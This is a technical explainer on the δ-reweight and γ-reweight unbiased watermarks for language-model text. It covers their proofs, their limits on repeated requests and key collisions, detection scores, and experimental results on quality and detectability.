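# Unbiased watermarks for language models: the δ-reweight and γ-reweight schemes of Hu and colleagues

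## What do δ-reweight and γ-reweight do to the choice of the next token?

A text watermark is a statistical signal that a language model's provider puts into the model's choice of words, using a secret key. The text looks ordinary to readers, but someone who holds the key can test a passage for the signal and estimate whether the model wrote it. The best-known early scheme made certain words more likely than the model had made them, which slightly changed what the model wrote. δ-reweight and γ-reweight (delta- and gamma-reweight) are two rules for inserting the signal that avoid this side effect, because each word keeps the probability the model gave it when averaged over all keys.

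Hu, Chen and colleagues, six researchers at the universities of Maryland, Pittsburgh and Waterloo, introduced both rules in *Unbiased Watermark for Large Language Models*. They first submitted the paper in May 2023, and it appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They challenged the belief, then common in the field, that a stronger watermark must reduce the quality of the text.

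### Drawing a token, with and without a key

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Typical vocabularies hold 50,000 tokens or more, according to *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, P. Usually the software draws the next token at random from P, appends it to the text and starts again.

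A watermark can replace that random draw. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" would work as the next word, and normally an arbitrary random number decides between them. With a watermark, the key and the last few words decide instead. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a random place, instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi could later work out from the list of moves where they came from.

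In the scheme of Hu and colleagues, the software feeds the key (1,024 random bits) and the most recent tokens into a hash function, which turns them into a number. That number seeds a pseudorandom generator, whose output is the watermark code, E. Anyone with the key can recompute E from the text, but it looks random to everyone else. Which recent tokens go into the hash matters a lot for whole texts, but for a single token E only needs to behave like a random draw.

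Providers have several reasons to want this. Kirchenbauer and colleagues list fake news, bots that manipulate elections, cheating on coursework, and the need to keep machine-written text out of later models' training data. Hu and colleagues add evidence of ownership. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has also required providers serving the European market to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks on the company's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2. These watermarks use a version of SynthID-Text, a 2024 Google DeepMind scheme, rather than δ-reweight or γ-reweight, but they follow the same design principle of changing only the source of the randomness.

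The new duty revived an old worry about text quality. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarises a dispute in which critics argued that a watermark must by definition make text worse because it influences word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. Whether a watermark must make text worse depends on its rule for choosing words, and the critics' argument has some merit for the green list.

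### The green list and its bias

The green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues uses a hash of the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half. The "hard" version bars every red token. A detector that can rebuild the lists counts the green tokens, which make up about half of ordinary text and all of hard-watermarked text.

The hard list works badly when the model has little choice. In many texts "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", but the hard list would forbid "Obama" half the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore prefer a "soft" version, which adds a constant to the logit of each green token before the softmax and forbids no tokens. They call this constant δ and the green share of the vocabulary γ. These parameters are unrelated to δ-reweight and γ-reweight.

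Hu and colleagues show the bias of both versions with a vocabulary of two tokens, where P gives 0.9 to a and 0.1 to b. One token is green and the other red, and either is equally likely to be green. Under the hard list, a gets probability 1 when it is green and 0 when it is red, so its average probability is 0.5 regardless of what P gives it.

The soft list does better. A boost of 2 multiplies the weight of the green token by e², about 7.39. When a is green, its probability rises from 0.9 to about 0.985. When b is green, a's probability falls to about 0.549. The average is about 0.767, so b is now picked nearly one time in four instead of one time in ten. The average falls because probabilities can't exceed 1, so a likely token gains little from a boost but loses a lot when a rival gets one. Hu and colleagues note that a's average stays below 0.9 for every positive boost. The drop is smaller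 when a's original probability is closer to 1. If a had started at 0.99, the same boost would have lowered its probability to about 0.965 on average.

### What "unbiased" requires

Hu and colleagues describe any such scheme as a reweighting function. It consists of a set of possible watermark codes, a probability distribution over those codes, and a rule R that takes the model's next-token distribution P and one code E and returns a new distribution, Q = R_E(P). The software draws the next token from Q. The reweighting function is unbiased if, for every possible P, the average of Q over all codes equals P.

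The condition must hold for every distribution. The soft green list meets it when tokens a and b each have probability 0.5, because a gains as much probability when it is green as it loses when it is red. It does not meet the condition when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so it is not unbiased.

A toy case from the same paper shows that a watermark can meet this condition and still carry a signal. Suppose a service returns a random bit, 0 or 1. The provider picks a secret key, also a random bit, and the service returns the key. A user who asks once sees a fair coin flip and learns nothing from it, while the provider knew the answer in advance. A user who asks twice gets the same bit twice, so the guarantee for repeated requests needs extra machinery. For any particular code, then, Q may be very far from P, and it must differ from P for some codes to provide a signal, as long as the average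 of Q over all codes equals P.

The same equation has several names. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) call it "distortion-free" in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses "distribution-preserving", and *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) uses "single-token non-distortion", a term from the SynthID-Text paper. The reweighting view comes from Hu and colleagues, as *QuantileMark* (2026) acknowledges.

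The critics' argument does not hold for an unbiased rule, at least for one token. The watermark influences which token the model picks on a given occasion, but so does any random number generator used for sampling.

### δ-reweight: the code picks the token

In δ-reweight, the code E is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The scheme lays the tokens end to end along that interval in a fixed order, each with a length equal to its probability. It then gives probability 1 to the token where E lands and 0 to every other token.

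Suppose P gives 0.5 to a, 0.3 to b and 0.2 to c. Token a covers the stretch from 0 to 0.5, b the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, and c the rest. If E is 0.62, it falls in b's stretch, so Q gives b probability 1 and the model writes b. In the paper's formal wording, the rule selects the first token at which the running total of probability reaches E.

Token b gets probability 1 for codes in a stretch of width 0.3 and probability 0 for all other codes, so its average probability is 0.3, the same as under P. The average matches P for any token and any P, so δ-reweight is unbiased.

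This is inverse transform sampling, a textbook method of drawing from a distribution, and many programs without a watermark do much the same thing. The only difference is that E comes from the key and the preceding text. The δ in the name refers to the delta distribution, which puts all its weight on one point.

δ-reweight sometimes puts all the probability on an unlikely word, but only as often as ordinary sampling would have picked that word. A token with one chance in a thousand is therefore chosen for one in a thousand codes, on average.

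### γ-reweight: the code removes half the probability

γ-reweight is gentler, and a little harder to see through. The code E is now an order of the whole vocabulary, in which every order is equally likely. In practice the software shuffles the token list. Lay the tokens along the interval from 0 to 1 in the shuffled order, again with widths equal to their probabilities. Discard everything to the left of the midpoint, then stretch the right half by a factor of two so that it fills the interval. The new widths are Q, and the software draws the next token from Q in the normal random way.

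A token that lies wholly in the left half gets probability 0, and one wholly in the right half gets twice its old probability. A token that straddles the midpoint keeps only the part on the right, doubled. One formula covers all three cases. For a token t, let s₀ be the total probability of the tokens before t in the shuffled order, and let s₁ be that total with t included. Then

Q(t) = max(2s₁ − 1, 0) − max(2s₀ − 1, 0).

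Take the same P as before and suppose the shuffle gives the order b, a, c. Token b runs from 0 to 0.3, which is all to the left of the midpoint, so Q(b) = 0. Token a runs from 0.3 to 0.8. Its Q is max(0.6, 0) − max(−0.4, 0), or 0.6. Token c runs from 0.8 to 1 and gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. With three tokens there are only six orders, few enough to check the average by hand:

| Shuffled order | Q(a) | Q(b) | Q(c) |
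|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| b, a, c | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| b, c, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The averages return to P, although no single row equals it.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has too many orders to list, so the proof pairs each order with its reverse. Reversing the order flips the interval, so any part of a token that was left of the midpoint moves to the right of it, and vice versa. Each part of the token therefore survives in exactly one of the two orders, where it counts double, and the token's two new probabilities add up to 2P(t). In the table, token a gets 0.6 under the order b, a, c and 0.4 under its reverse, c, a, b. These sum to 1.0, twice its original probability of 0.5. Since an order and its reverse are equally likely, the average within each pair is P(t),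 and so is the average over all pairs.

The argument requires only that an order and its reverse be equally likely, so a coin flip between one fixed order and its reverse would be unbiased even without the full shuffle.

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) restates the rule in the same form and treats it as a special case of a related scheme, DiPmark. DiPmark has a parameter α between 0 and 0.5 and replaces max(2s − 1, 0) with max(s − α, 0) + max(s − (1 − α), 0). At α = 0.5 the two terms are equal, and the scheme is γ-reweight. At α = 0 the expression reduces to s, so Q equals P and there is no watermark.

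The two rules differ most in how much a single code can raise a token's probability. γ-reweight can at most double it, while δ-reweight can raise c from 0.2 to 1 and a rarer token by an even larger factor. Once E is fixed, δ-reweight fully determines the token, whereas γ-reweight still samples from the tokens that keep a nonzero probability. A detector that can compute P and Q gets more evidence per token from the larger increases under δ-reweight.

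Both rules preserve the original probabilities on average in the example where the green list failed, with token a at 0.9 and token b at 0.1. δ-reweight selects token a for nine-tenths of the codes. With γ-reweight, token a has probability 0.8 under Q when it is placed first and 1 when token b is placed first, which averages to 0.9.

### A certain token carries no signal

For the same pair, the signal weakens as a becomes more likely. When a has probability 0.9, γ-reweight can move it only between 0.8 and 1. At 0.99, the range narrows to between 0.98 and 1. When a is certain, γ-reweight cannot change its probability and δ-reweight returns a for every code, so neither scheme leaves a signal.

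No unbiased rule can avoid this. If P(a) = 1, the average of Q(a) over codes must also be 1. Since probabilities cannot exceed 1, Q(a) must be 1 for every code, apart from codes that never occur. A text made of such tokens therefore looks the same with or without the watermark. Hu and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their method, which works only where P has high entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. Anthropic's example of a word that cannot carry a watermark is "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia".

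Later work treats the limit as general. *TRACE* (2026), which concerns watermarks in the decisions of AI agents, states that no distortion-free rule can make a deterministic decision vary with the key. It also proves that, under its own sampling rule, the expected score of a decision exceeds that of a deterministic one by at least half the decision's entropy, so small amounts of choice add up over a long enough record. *TTMark* (2026) likewise treats entropy as a primary bottleneck for signal strength.

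This matters because models are quite often nearly certain of the next token. Tsur and colleagues report that in routine tasks, for Llama and Mistral models, the top token holds at least half the probability in over 90% of next-token distributions. A top token at 0.5 still leaves plenty of room for the watermark's signal, as the table above shows, but the signal is spread unevenly through everyday text. Code tends to carry less of it than prose, because a wrong token may break the program.

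Beam search has the same problem. It keeps several candidate continuations at once and finally returns the one with the highest overall score. Because it makes no random draw, its output is fixed, and a rule that must reproduce the original output distribution has to return that same output. Hu and colleagues accordingly call it challenging to combine their watermark with beam search. The green list works with beam search because it changes the scores themselves, so the search favors sequences rich in green tokens. In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues on 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small model of the time, the detector caught 98.4% of passages under ordinary sampling and 99.6% under beam search with four candidates.

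## Does the guarantee hold for whole texts and repeated requests?

An unbiased rule's guarantee covers one token at a time, but a summary contains dozens of tokens, and a provider may answer millions of requests with the same key. The guarantee extends to a whole text only if the generator uses an independent code for each token, and to many requests only if the provider also keeps a record of the codes it has already used.

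### A separate code for each token

Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it. If the provider uses a single code for the whole text, δ-reweight picks the same bit every time, so the text is all 0s or all 1s. Each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when averaged over codes, but half of all ten-bit texts are now all 0s, when only 1 in 1,024 should be.

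Their Theorem 5 gives the condition that prevents this. If the rule is unbiased and the codes are drawn independently, then the probability of any whole text, averaged over the codes, equals its probability under the original model. The proof works backwards from the last token. A text's probability is a product with one factor per token, and the last code affects only the last factor. Averaging over that code turns the last factor into the original model's probability for that token. The same step works for each earlier token in turn. If two tokens share a code, the step fails because averaging over it changes both factors at once.

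Detection requires the same codes that were used to generate the text, so the provider can't draw fresh codes and discard them. Hu and colleagues instead compute each code by hashing the key with the most recent tokens. They call these tokens the context code and use five of them in their experiments, or fewer near the start of a text. Different contexts give codes that look independent.

The proof assumes that the key is a table holding an independent random code for every possible context. Hu and colleagues' implementation only imitates this table, using a 1,024-bit key and the standard hash function SHA-256. The proof therefore establishes exact equality only for the ideal table.

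### Skipping the watermark when a context recurs

Contexts sometimes recur within a text. A contract may repeat "the party of the first part" dozens of times, and the same five tokens always produce the same code. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in a related scheme where the code fully determines the token, the generator can choose the same token at each repeat and fall into a loop.

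Hu and colleagues avoid this by leaving the token unmarked whenever its context code has already occurred. Their Algorithm 1 keeps a context code history and does the following for each token:

1. The model computes the next-token distribution P from the prompt and the text so far.
2. The generator takes the most recent tokens as the context code.
3. If the history already contains that context code, the generator sets Q equal to P.
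4. Otherwise it adds the context code to the history, hashes it with the key to get E, and applies δ-reweight or γ-reweight to turn P into Q.
5. The generator draws the token from Q and appends it to the text.

An unmarked token is drawn from P as usual, so skipping introduces no bias. The marked tokens all have different contexts, which satisfies the condition of Theorem 5.

Hu and colleagues describe repeats as rare in practice. Sander and colleagues, who hash three tokens instead of five, say the same and leave this safeguard out of their main tests. But repeats can cause serious problems when they occur. Hu and colleagues give the example of a request for random bits with five dots between every two digits. The dots fill the whole context, so every digit after the first has the same code. Without the history, δ-reweight would return the same digit each time.

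### One output and several outputs

Hu and colleagues define the guarantee for requests through n-shot undetectability. Fix a prompt a and take any n texts x¹, …, xⁿ. Write P(x | a) for the probability that the original model answers the prompt with x, and P_w(x | a; k) for the same probability under the watermark with key k. The watermark is n-shot undetectable if

P(x¹ | a) × … × P(xⁿ | a) = the average over keys k of P_w(x¹ | a; k) × … × P_w(xⁿ | a; k).

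With n = 1, this is the whole-text guarantee of Theorem 5. A larger n also requires each combination of n texts to be as likely as it would be without a watermark.

A second property, downstream invariance, requires any score of a single output to have the same average with and without the watermark. One-shot undetectability guarantees this, because the average of a given score depends only on how likely each text is. The guarantee therefore covers translation scores, human ratings and the share of programs that pass their tests, even if no one measures them.

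The guarantee doesn't cover scores that depend on several outputs together, such as diversity. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer with probability 0.1, and the watermark raises this to 0.2 for half the keys and lowers it to 0 for the rest. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of getting that answer twice in two requests with the same key is half of 0.04, or 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the original model. The excess equals the variance of the answer's probability across keys, so repeats become more common whenever that probability depends on the key.

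This matters to people who ask for several attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts, five independent attempts include a solution about 83% of the time. If the watermark makes all five attempts identical, the chance is only 30%.

### The quality test

Hu and colleagues tested quality on two tasks. BART-large, a model with 400 million parameters, summarised 11,490 news articles, and MBart translated 1,999 English texts into Romanian. Lower perplexity means that a text is easier for a language model to predict. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with human summaries, and BLEU measures it with human translations. Higher is better for both.

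| Watermark | Perplexity of summaries | ROUGE-1 of summaries | BLEU of translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.024 | 38.56 | 21.8 |
| δ-reweight | 5.022 | 38.57 | 21.7 |
| γ-reweight | 5.019 | 38.60 | 21.8 |
| Green list, boost of 1 | 5.313 | 38.20 | 21.0 |
| Green list, boost of 2 | 6.253 | 37.17 | 19.5 |

The differences between the first three rows are well within the margins of error, which are about 0.018 for perplexity and 0.3 for BLEU. A green-list boost of 2 raised perplexity by nearly a quarter. Poems by Llama 2, a larger model, showed the same pattern, with a perplexity of 2.73 without a watermark, 2.71 with either unbiased rule and 3.92 with the boost of 2.

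Theorem 5 predicts the equality, so the experiment mainly checks that the software does what the proof assumes. It also scores each output separately, so it could not have detected a loss of diversity among outputs.

Sander and colleagues ran a more demanding test in 2026 on Qwen 3.5-27B, using Meta's TextSeal watermark, which is also unbiased for each token. At the lower of two temperatures, average accuracy over 12 benchmarks was 70.6% both with and without the watermark. At the higher temperature, it was 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the watermark lowered the score from 97.0% to 93.3% at the lower temperature. The researchers traced the extra failures to missing import lines, and found that changing the random seed or the key moved benchmark scores by similar amounts. Human raters compared 6,000 pairs of answers. They preferred the watermarked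 answer in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620, and rated the rest as ties.

### What repeated requests cost

Hu and colleagues also claim in their abstract that users cannot discern whether a provider has added a watermark. Their Corollary 15 gives the conditions. If the provider carries the history over from each request to the next, the service is n-shot undetectable for every n. If the provider clears the history after every request, only the one-shot guarantee remains. Clearing it after each batch of b requests gives b-shot undetectability, the version the researchers used in their experiments.

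A permanent history takes storage that grows with the number of outputs, and a service that runs on many machines would have to share the history among them. Keeping a permanent history also weakens the watermark over time, because once the generator has marked the token after a common five-token phrase, it never marks a token after that phrase again. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* treats very infrequent clearing of the history as unrealistic because the watermark would be weak on average.

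Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict Corollary 15 in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, where they prove that no detectable scheme can preserve the model's distribution when users repeat a prompt under a fixed key. They also introduce UWBench, a benchmark for unbiased watermarks. Yihan Wu and Heng Huang worked on both this paper and the original.

If a watermark is detectable, then for at least some keys the outputs must follow a different distribution from the original model's. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures the overlap between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlaps for independent outputs multiply, so an overlap of 0.99 for one output shrinks to less than 0.01 for 500. With enough requests, the two distributions become almost perfectly distinguishable.

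Both results are correct, because the proof assumes that every request under a fixed key draws independently from the same distribution. A permanent history breaks that assumption by making each answer depend on what the service has written before. It preserves the distribution by removing the watermark from tokens where repetition would expose it. For the service that returns one random bit per request, the key determines the first answer, and every later answer is an ordinary coin flip with no watermark. Users therefore see fair, independent flips. With longer texts, the second answer to a prompt starts out unmarked, and marking resumes once the text reaches a context that the service has not used.

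Wu, Cui and colleagues also measured the shift. They fixed the key, generated 1,000 outputs for each of ten prompts, and compared the average score for each prompt with the unmarked model's average. For translation, the absolute difference in BLEU, averaged over the prompts, was 1.90 with γ-reweight, compared with 0.12 between two unmarked copies of the model. A green-list boost of 2 gave almost the same difference, 2.00.

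γ-reweight still appears to harm translations less than the green list does. When the same researchers generated one output for each of 1,000 prompts, BLEU was 20.2 without a watermark, 20.6 with γ-reweight and 17.9 with the green list. This is probably because a fixed key makes γ-reweight a little better on some prompts and a little worse on others, so the differences cancel out, while the green list mostly lowers scores. The shift also didn't show up in the perplexity of summaries, where the gap was 0.157 with γ-reweight and 0.183 between the unmarked copies.

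### Key collisions

In an earlier paper, *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) sort these guarantees into three levels. A watermark is step-wise distortion-free if it preserves the distribution of each token, weakly distortion-free if it preserves the distribution of one whole text, and strongly distortion-free if it preserves the joint distribution of any number of texts. The weak level corresponds to one-shot undetectability and the strong level to n-shot undetectability for every n. Four of the original six authors, including Hu, also co-wrote this paper.

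A key collision occurs when the generator uses the same combination of secret key and context twice. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that when collisions occur, a watermark can reach the strong level only if it never changes P, in which case it carries no signal. They also prove that an unbiased rule without collisions reaches the strong level, which agrees with Corollary 15.

Hu and colleagues call collisions inevitable because the number of possible contexts is finite. That argument is weaker than it sounds for five-token contexts, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ of them, far more than any service will use. In practice, collisions happen long before the possible contexts run out because people reuse prompts and phrases. Hu and colleagues concede that a method with an unlimited supply of keys might avoid collisions.

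A new secret key for every request would provide such a supply, but the detector would then have to try every key, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. If testing one key wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary texts, testing 1,000 keys at the same threshold wrongly flags about 63% of them.

Collisions do more damage under δ-reweight than under γ-reweight. The paper measures this by the average amount of probability that a fixed code moves from some tokens to others. For the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this average is 0.62 for δ-reweight and about 0.43 for γ-reweight. A repeated code leaves some random choice under γ-reweight but none under δ-reweight. In a test with 1,000 prompts and 100 outputs per prompt, the BLEU gap was 5.54 for δ-reweight, 1.24 for γ-reweight and 0.77 between two unmarked models.

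### Can outsiders notice the watermark?

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* tested whether someone without the key could tell that a service uses one of these schemes. It reports p-values, which are the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no watermark. With a history that the provider clears periodically, the median p-values for γ-reweight were 2.1 × 10⁻³ on Mistral 7B, 5.3 × 10⁻³ on Llama 2 13B and 4.4 × 10⁻³ on Llama 2 70B. For δ-reweight they were 5.6 × 10⁻²⁷, 6.7 × 10⁻³² and 5.8 × 10⁻²⁸, in the same order. The same test gave values between 0.57 and 0.71 on the unmarked models.

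Dropping the history didn't hide the watermark either. A different test detected both schemes on three models, with p-values that rounded to 0.000. These results refute the claim of undetectability for the setups a provider is most likely to use. They don't contradict Corollary 15, because none of the tests used a permanent history.

How much this matters depends on whether the provider wants to keep its watermark secret. The paper warns that confirming a watermark's presence is often a first step towards forging or removing it. But some providers announce their watermarks, as Google did when it deployed SynthID-Text in Gemini. For their users, the loss of variety between repeated answers matters more in practice.

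### What other distortion-free schemes rely on

Several other schemes are unbiased for a single token and differ in how they extend that guarantee to whole texts and repeated requests. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described one of the first, Gumbel-max sampling, in a 2022 lecture. The generator uses the key and the recent tokens to compute a pseudorandom number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It raises each R to the power 1/p, where p is the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest result. The result is R² for a token with p = 0.5 and R¹⁰ for one with p = 0.1. A higher power makes a number between 0 and 1 smaller, so likelier tokens tend to get larger results, and each token is picked with exactly its original probability.

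Like δ-reweight, Gumbel-max sampling depends on fresh contexts. Hu and colleagues found nothing like a context code history in Aaronson's description of the method, so they could not say whether it offers n-shot undetectability. Sander and colleagues point out that without such a history, the same prompt and key always produce the same text.

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind scheme, chooses each token through a tournament decided by pseudorandom scores. Sander and colleagues describe two levels of guarantee for it. Single-token non-distortion is the same as the unbiased condition. Single-sequence non-distortion covers one whole response and requires the generator to skip watermarking when a context has already occurred in that response. This is equivalent to clearing the context code history after every request, and it also gives a one-shot guarantee. In the repeated-prompt test by Wu, Cui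 and colleagues, SynthID-Text had a BLEU gap of 2.53, somewhat larger than γ-reweight's.

Kuditipudi and colleagues (2023) use a generator that reads its random numbers from a fixed, circular list instead of hashing the text, and starts each response at a random position. Repeated phrases therefore cause no collisions, but the length of the list limits variety. With 256 entries, a prompt can have at most 256 different answers, and by a formula in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, 1,000 requests would produce about 251 of them. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, name this lack of diversity as one of the scheme's two main drawbacks. One version of the scheme had a BLEU gap of 5.07, the largest that Wu, Cui and colleagues measured.

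Christ and colleagues (2023) promise undetectability over many requests without a stored history, provided the observer has limited computing power. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which shows that the distributions diverge but not that anyone could detect the difference in a feasible amount of time. Wang and Shang judge that none of the schemes with this kind of guarantee is practical yet, and note that the scheme of Christ and colleagues does not withstand edits to the text.

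Hu and colleagues say that their approach, unlike that of Christ and colleagues, uses extra storage to provide a guarantee that holds however much computing power the observer has. This is true of the ideal table of codes in their proof, but the version they ran uses SHA-256 and a 1,024-bit key, so an observer with unlimited computing power could try every key. In practice, their guarantee relies on both a limit on the observer's computing power and the permanent history.

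## How is the watermark detected, and what must the detector know?

A detector with the key can recompute the watermark code behind each token and check whether the text follows the codes more closely than expected by chance. The main detector of Hu and colleagues also needs the model's probabilities, which depend on the prompt and the generation settings. It is powerful under ideal conditions, but hard to use when any of this information is missing.

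### A score with a guaranteed false positive rate

Hu and colleagues treat detection as a test of whether the text came from the model watermarked with a given key or, under the null hypothesis, from the unmarked model. The detector gives each token a score, adds up the scores and flags the text if the total reaches a threshold.

Their Theorem 8 gives the threshold. Suppose that on unmarked text, every token's score s has an expected exp(s) of at most 1, whatever came before it. Then the probability that the total score reaches t is at most e^(−t).

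The proof uses the fact that the exponential of the total is the product of the exponentials of the scores. Averaging over the tokens one at a time, from last to first, shows that the expected product is at most 1. A positive quantity with a mean of at most 1 reaches e^t with probability at most e^(−t), because otherwise those cases alone would push the mean above 1.

The detector therefore sets the threshold at −log α (natural logarithm) to keep the false positive rate at or below α. For α = 0.001, the threshold is 6.91, whatever the length of the text.

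Scores of this kind also let a detector check the text repeatedly, as Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) explain for watermarks in general in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*. Under the same condition, the probability that the running total ever reaches −log α is also at most α, so a detector can check after every token and stop at the first crossing without causing extra false alarms. Repeated checks with an ordinary p-value would increase the false-alarm rate.

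### The log-likelihood ratio

Many scores meet the condition, including a useless one that gives every token 0. Hu and colleagues look for the score with the highest average on watermarked text. The solution is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) score,

s = log(Q(x)/P(x)),

where x is the observed token. The score is positive if the code made the token more likely and negative if it made the token less likely. It meets the condition exactly, because averaging Q(x)/P(x) over tokens drawn from P gives the sum of Q, which is 1. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test with the same false positive rate catches more watermarked text, provided the detector knows P and Q exactly.

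Take the earlier example, in which P gives 0.5 to a, 0.3 to b and 0.2 to c. Under δ-reweight the chosen token has Q = 1, so its score is −log P(x). That is 0.69 for a, 1.20 for b and 1.61 for c. Weighted by how often each token comes up, the average is

0.5 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 1.03,

which is the entropy of P.

γ-reweight can at most double a token's probability, so no token can score above log 2, or 0.69. With the shuffled order b, a, c, Q is 0.6 for a, 0 for b and 0.4 for c. Token a then scores log 1.2, or 0.18, and c scores log 2, for an average of 0.39. The average over all six orders is 0.58.

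Su and colleagues prove that in any unbiased scheme where the code fully determines the token, the average evidence per token equals the entropy of P. δ-reweight is one of these schemes. γ-reweight leaves part of the choice to ordinary random sampling, which the detector can't reconstruct. Its shortfall of 0.45 is the average entropy still left in Q.

### Surviving an impossible token

The LLR score is minus infinity when Q(x) = 0, because it takes the logarithm of zero. The generator never produces such a token, so this can't happen on an unedited text if the detector knows P exactly. But a single edit can introduce one, which makes the total score minus infinity regardless of the other tokens. This is especially likely with δ-reweight, which gives every token but one a probability of 0. An edited token also changes the context of the next five tokens, so the detector computes the wrong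 codes for them.

Hu and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the observed token follows an unknown distribution Q′ within total variation distance d of Q. This means that moving at most d of probability between tokens turns Q into Q′. Their maximin score is the one whose lowest average across all such Q′ is highest.

This works like a contest in which the detector picks the scores and an opponent then picks Q′ to make the expected score as low as possible. The opponent's best move is to shift probability d from the highest-scoring tokens to the lowest-scoring ones. This lowers the expected score by d times the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so a narrower gap reduces the loss. The solution is to limit the ratio Q/P at both ends and leave it unchanged in between.

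For the order b, a, c, the ratios are 1.2 for a, 0 for b and 2 for c. With d = 0.1, the calculation goes as follows:

- Token c has the highest ratio. Taking 0.1 from its Q leaves 0.3, and 0.3/0.2 gives an upper limit of 1.5.
- Token b has the lowest ratio. Adding 0.1 to its Q gives 0.1/0.3, a lower limit of 0.33.
- Token a's ratio of 1.2 lies between the limits and doesn't change.

The scores are now 0.18 for a, −1.10 for b and 0.41 for c. An impossible token lowers the total by 1.10 instead of making it minus infinity, but c adds less to the total than before. The condition of Theorem 8 still holds, because 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1. If d reaches 0.3, the distance between Q and P in this example, the opponent can turn Q into P and every score becomes 0.

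The best d depends on how heavily someone has edited the text, which is unknown during detection. Hu and colleagues try 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and keep the highest total. This gives an unmarked text 11 chances to cross the threshold, so the bound in their Theorem 9 includes a factor of 11. The threshold rises from −log α to −log α + log 11, or from 6.91 to 9.31 for α = 0.001. They note that the maximin score tolerates some editing but was not designed to withstand deliberate attacks.

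### Does the guarantee protect human writers?

Theorem 8 covers text from the unmarked model, but the people most worried about false accusations write their own text, and their words don't follow P. The plain LLR score still protects them. Because the rule is unbiased, the average of Q(x) over random codes is P(x) for any fixed token x, so the average of Q(x)/P(x) is 1, whoever chose x. This holds even if the detector's estimate of P is poor, as long as the estimate gives x some probability and no context repeats. A poor estimate makes the detector miss watermarks but doesn't increase false accusations.

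Limiting the ratio weakens this protection. Under δ-reweight with d = 0.1 and the same P, the average exponential of the score is 0.97 for a writer who chooses a, but 1.04 for one who chooses c. It is exactly 1 only when the tokens follow P. Hu and colleagues describe a further adjustment that would keep the bound valid whenever the true P is within a small distance d′ of the estimate. They implemented it but set d′ to 0 in all their experiments.

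### How much text the detector needs

Hu and colleagues measured the maximin score on the news summaries and Romanian translations from their quality test. Dividing the threshold of 9.31 by the average score gives the length at which a typical text reaches it:

| Task | Rule | Average score per token | Tokens needed at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | δ-reweight | 0.878 | 11 |
| Summarisation | γ-reweight | 0.221 | 43 |
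| Translation | δ-reweight | 0.419 | 23 |
| Translation | γ-reweight | 0.106 | 89 |

Scores vary a lot from token to token, so many texts of these lengths would fall short, and reliable detection takes longer texts. The translations score about half as much as the summaries, presumably because a source sentence leaves the model less choice. The token counts are a poor guide to current systems because BART and MBart are old, small models, and the entropy of newer ones may be quite different.

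In one example, Hu and colleagues asked OPT-6.7B, a model from 2022, what a watermark is and what it is for. A δ-reweight answer of 29 words had a total score of 75.9, so its p-value is at most 1.2 × 10⁻³². A γ-reweight answer of 53 words scored 32.9, for a bound of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. An unmarked answer scored 0.30. Its bound was 8.14, which is no evidence of a watermark because a p-value can never exceed 1.

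### When the detector has the wrong probabilities

All these results assume that the detector computes the same P as the generator did. To do so it needs the same model, the same prompt and the same sampling settings. One setting is the temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier when it is low and evens out the probabilities when it is high. Another is top-k sampling, which discards all but the k likeliest tokens. Hu and colleagues generated summaries at temperature 1 with k = 50, then gave the detector one wrong input at a time:

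| What the detector used | δ-reweight | γ-reweight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 0.878 | 0.220 |
| k = 100 | 0.582 | 0.219 |
| k = 20 | 0.520 | 0.212 |
| No top-k limit | 0.377 | 0.216 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.133 |
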